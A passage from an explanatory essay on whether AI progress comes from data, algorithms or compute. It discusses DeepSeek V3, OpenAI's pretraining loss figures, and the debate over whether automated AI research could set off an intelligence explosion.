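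Better data may matter more than better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. (This Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the SemiAnalysis analyst.) They held computing at 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing would have, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But better data can itself be expensive, as DeepSeek has found with expert labelling.

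These results give a range for how much AI would improve if spending stayed flat. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023 for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1.3-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Growth in effective compute with flat spending | Share of recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2-fold | What the full pace would require | 13.7-fold | 100% |
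| 2.7-fold | Older estimates, unaffected by spending | 4.0-fold | 53% |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.8-fold | 39% |
| 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.0-fold | 26% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a leading laboratory, which would freeze its budget at a far higher level than these small runs used.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that scale dependence would make only a modest difference there. He gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year later, trains another with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To measure the gain without a larger budget, it should test the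 new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

The correction is small because the company compares models only a year apart, and its budget just tripled in that time. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods over a decade in which budgets grew by many orders of magnitude. But Davidson's figures are made up, and only the companies could supply real ones.

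### How much computing does a discovery take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the computing used in the experiments that introduced each one. Limiting total computing to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them, and so would limiting hardware to eight H100s. A quarter took almost no arithmetic because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result, but testing some of them took hundreds or thousands of chips.

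DeepSeek developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett found in V3. The costs below use V3's price per operation.

| DeepSeek's work | FLOP in the original experiments | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained and shared experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | $193,000 |
| Latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | $253,000 |
| Testing a method of training models to fill gaps in text | 8.6 × 10²² | $140,000 |
| Bias balancing | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $4,500 |
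| Two-token prediction | 1.7 × 10²³ | $282,000 |
| Total | 5.4 × 10²³ | $872,000 |

Less than $1 million is very little for methods that helped save tens of millions of GPU hours compared with Llama. But Barnett counted only published experiments, so failed ideas and early attempts are missing. Testing a new method at a realistic size can also take far more compute than the first demonstration. The trials of bias balancing in V3's technical report used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 65 times as much as the experiments in the original paper.

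Discoveries are also becoming more expensive. The computing used to develop each improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. Barnett estimates that chip performance per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $1.6 million at V3's price. A medium-sized company could afford that, but perhaps not the many failed experiments that come before a success.

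Barnett concludes that limits on computing would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very strict. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests it disagrees. Barnett's list leaves out whatever the leading laboratories found and kept secret, so it can't show what that spending produced.

### Can researchers replace chips?

If a laboratory can't afford more computing, it might hire more researchers, who could design better experiments and waste fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They assume that research effort F depends on computing K and labour L in a standard economic form:

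F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses σ% more computing per researcher. Enough extra labour can always make up for a fixed amount of computing if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the amount of computing limits research effort however many researchers there are.

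Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured computing power in operations and −0.10 when they measured it in experiments close to the size of a frontier model. σ cannot be negative in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

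A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Over some period, wages stay the same, the price of a computing operation falls tenfold, frontier training runs become 100 times larger, and laboratories use 100 times as many operations per researcher.

- **Counting operations:** Computing became ten times cheaper relative to labour, and its use per researcher rose 100-fold. Laboratories responded strongly to the price, and σ is 2.
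- **Counting frontier experiments:** Each experiment needs 100 times as many operations, so it costs ten times more than before. Yet the number of experiments per researcher has not changed. Laboratories did not respond to the price at all, and σ is 0.

The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what works from small, cheap experiments, they can get by with less computing. If they have to test ideas near the size of the next model, they will need more computing as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu allow for predicting large results from small runs, but this keeps a laboratory's computing needs from growing with the frontier only if researchers keep getting better at making those predictions.

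The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments per laboratory in advance, and the second estimate depends on that number. The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, with a different way of calculating the price of computing.

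### What DeepSeek adds

DeepSeek is good evidence that a fairly small team can find large savings. Its workarounds for slow connections between chips also fit Barnett's expectation that researchers with little computing power will look for different kinds of improvement.

But DeepSeek was short of chips only by the standards of its American rivals. High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year if it ran as efficiently as V3's chips later did. That is more than 60 times the computing used in the five sets of experiments above. Even if trading and other models took most of it, DeepSeek could still run many experiments that failed and test new methods on models far too large for a team with eight chips.

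DeepSeek also got much of its research from others. Twelve of V3's 17 improvements, including the Transformer, came from outside DeepSeek. Those twelve took about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP of computing, slightly more than DeepSeek's own five. Most of it went into Meta's experiments with multi-token prediction, which used more than twice as much computing as DeepSeek's version. Barnett adds that developers tend to cite their own work, so five in 17 probably overstates DeepSeek's contribution.

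V3 therefore supports a limited version of the efficiency claim. Technical ideas greatly reduced the computing needed for its final training run, but they came from an industry whose research budgets were growing quickly. V3 doesn't show how many such ideas would have appeared if spending across the industry had stayed flat.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released a rare series of internal measurements, the pretraining loss of its models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted laboratories to use the measure to coordinate on safety.

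The research organisation METR analysed loss figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

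From these values, the earlier period seems unusually slow. GPT-4's loss was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, about the same drop as the slow trend implies for the whole period up to early 2026. OpenAI's base models must have improved very little in the three years after GPT-4, which makes the later fall look more dramatic.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation for the break. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and that when it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use the much larger stock of chips it had built up. gw treats this as the default explanation unless a better one is found, and does not claim it is established.

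Outsiders can't tell from loss alone whether a model improved through better algorithms or more spending, because loss depends on effective compute, which combines physical compute with algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new model's loss implies a 30-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI might have used ten times as many operations with methods three times as efficient, or three times as many with methods ten times as efficient. Both would produce the same loss. To distinguish them, outsiders would need to know the physical compute used in each run, and preferably the losses of models trained at the same size with the old and new methods. Even then, a purely algorithmic gain could have depended on expensive experiments. OpenAI was on course to triple its computing budget that year, so it could run far more of them.

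Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) when Anthropic published its own loss curve. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Loss can also improve faster than capability. Broader capability measures show no break in 2026 to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

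### The debate over an intelligence explosion

The relation between ideas and computing matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as progress so fast that it compresses years of advances into months or less. The version that worries them most in the near term is the most extreme form of the efficiency claim. AI systems improve software, the better software produces more capable and cheaper AI researchers, and these improve the software again, while the stock of chips barely changes.

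Whether algorithmic progress speeds up or fades depends partly on r, roughly the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, each improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

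Scale dependence could change that result. In Davidson's invented example, correcting for it shrinks the gain by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. If the published estimates had the same bias, the range would fall to about 0.9 to 1.4, and the lower end would no longer produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models.

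DeepSeek plays a small part in this debate. People who expect rapid acceleration can use V3 much as Sanderson and colleagues do, as a sign that progress would continue even if hardware were frozen. Sceptics can reply that V3's largest saving came from a method that needs scale, and that DeepSeek wanted more chips. Amodei combined both ideas in his essay on DeepSeek. He argued for more spending and for export controls, and also argued that AI systems that help build smarter ones could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

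V3 is not enough evidence to choose between these views, because it was a single large saving and an explosion requires many in rapid succession. DeepSeek's next major model also used three times as much pretraining compute, so the company has not shown what it could do with a fixed amount. And its results come mainly from human researchers, so they are weak evidence of what a vast number of automated researchers could find with the same chips.

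Evidence from inside Anthropic is more relevant but hard to check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) concludes that extra research labour, much of it from AI, had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but that a shortage could still appear later. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, so the doubling doesn't show what the same researchers, human or artificial, would have achieved on a flat budget.
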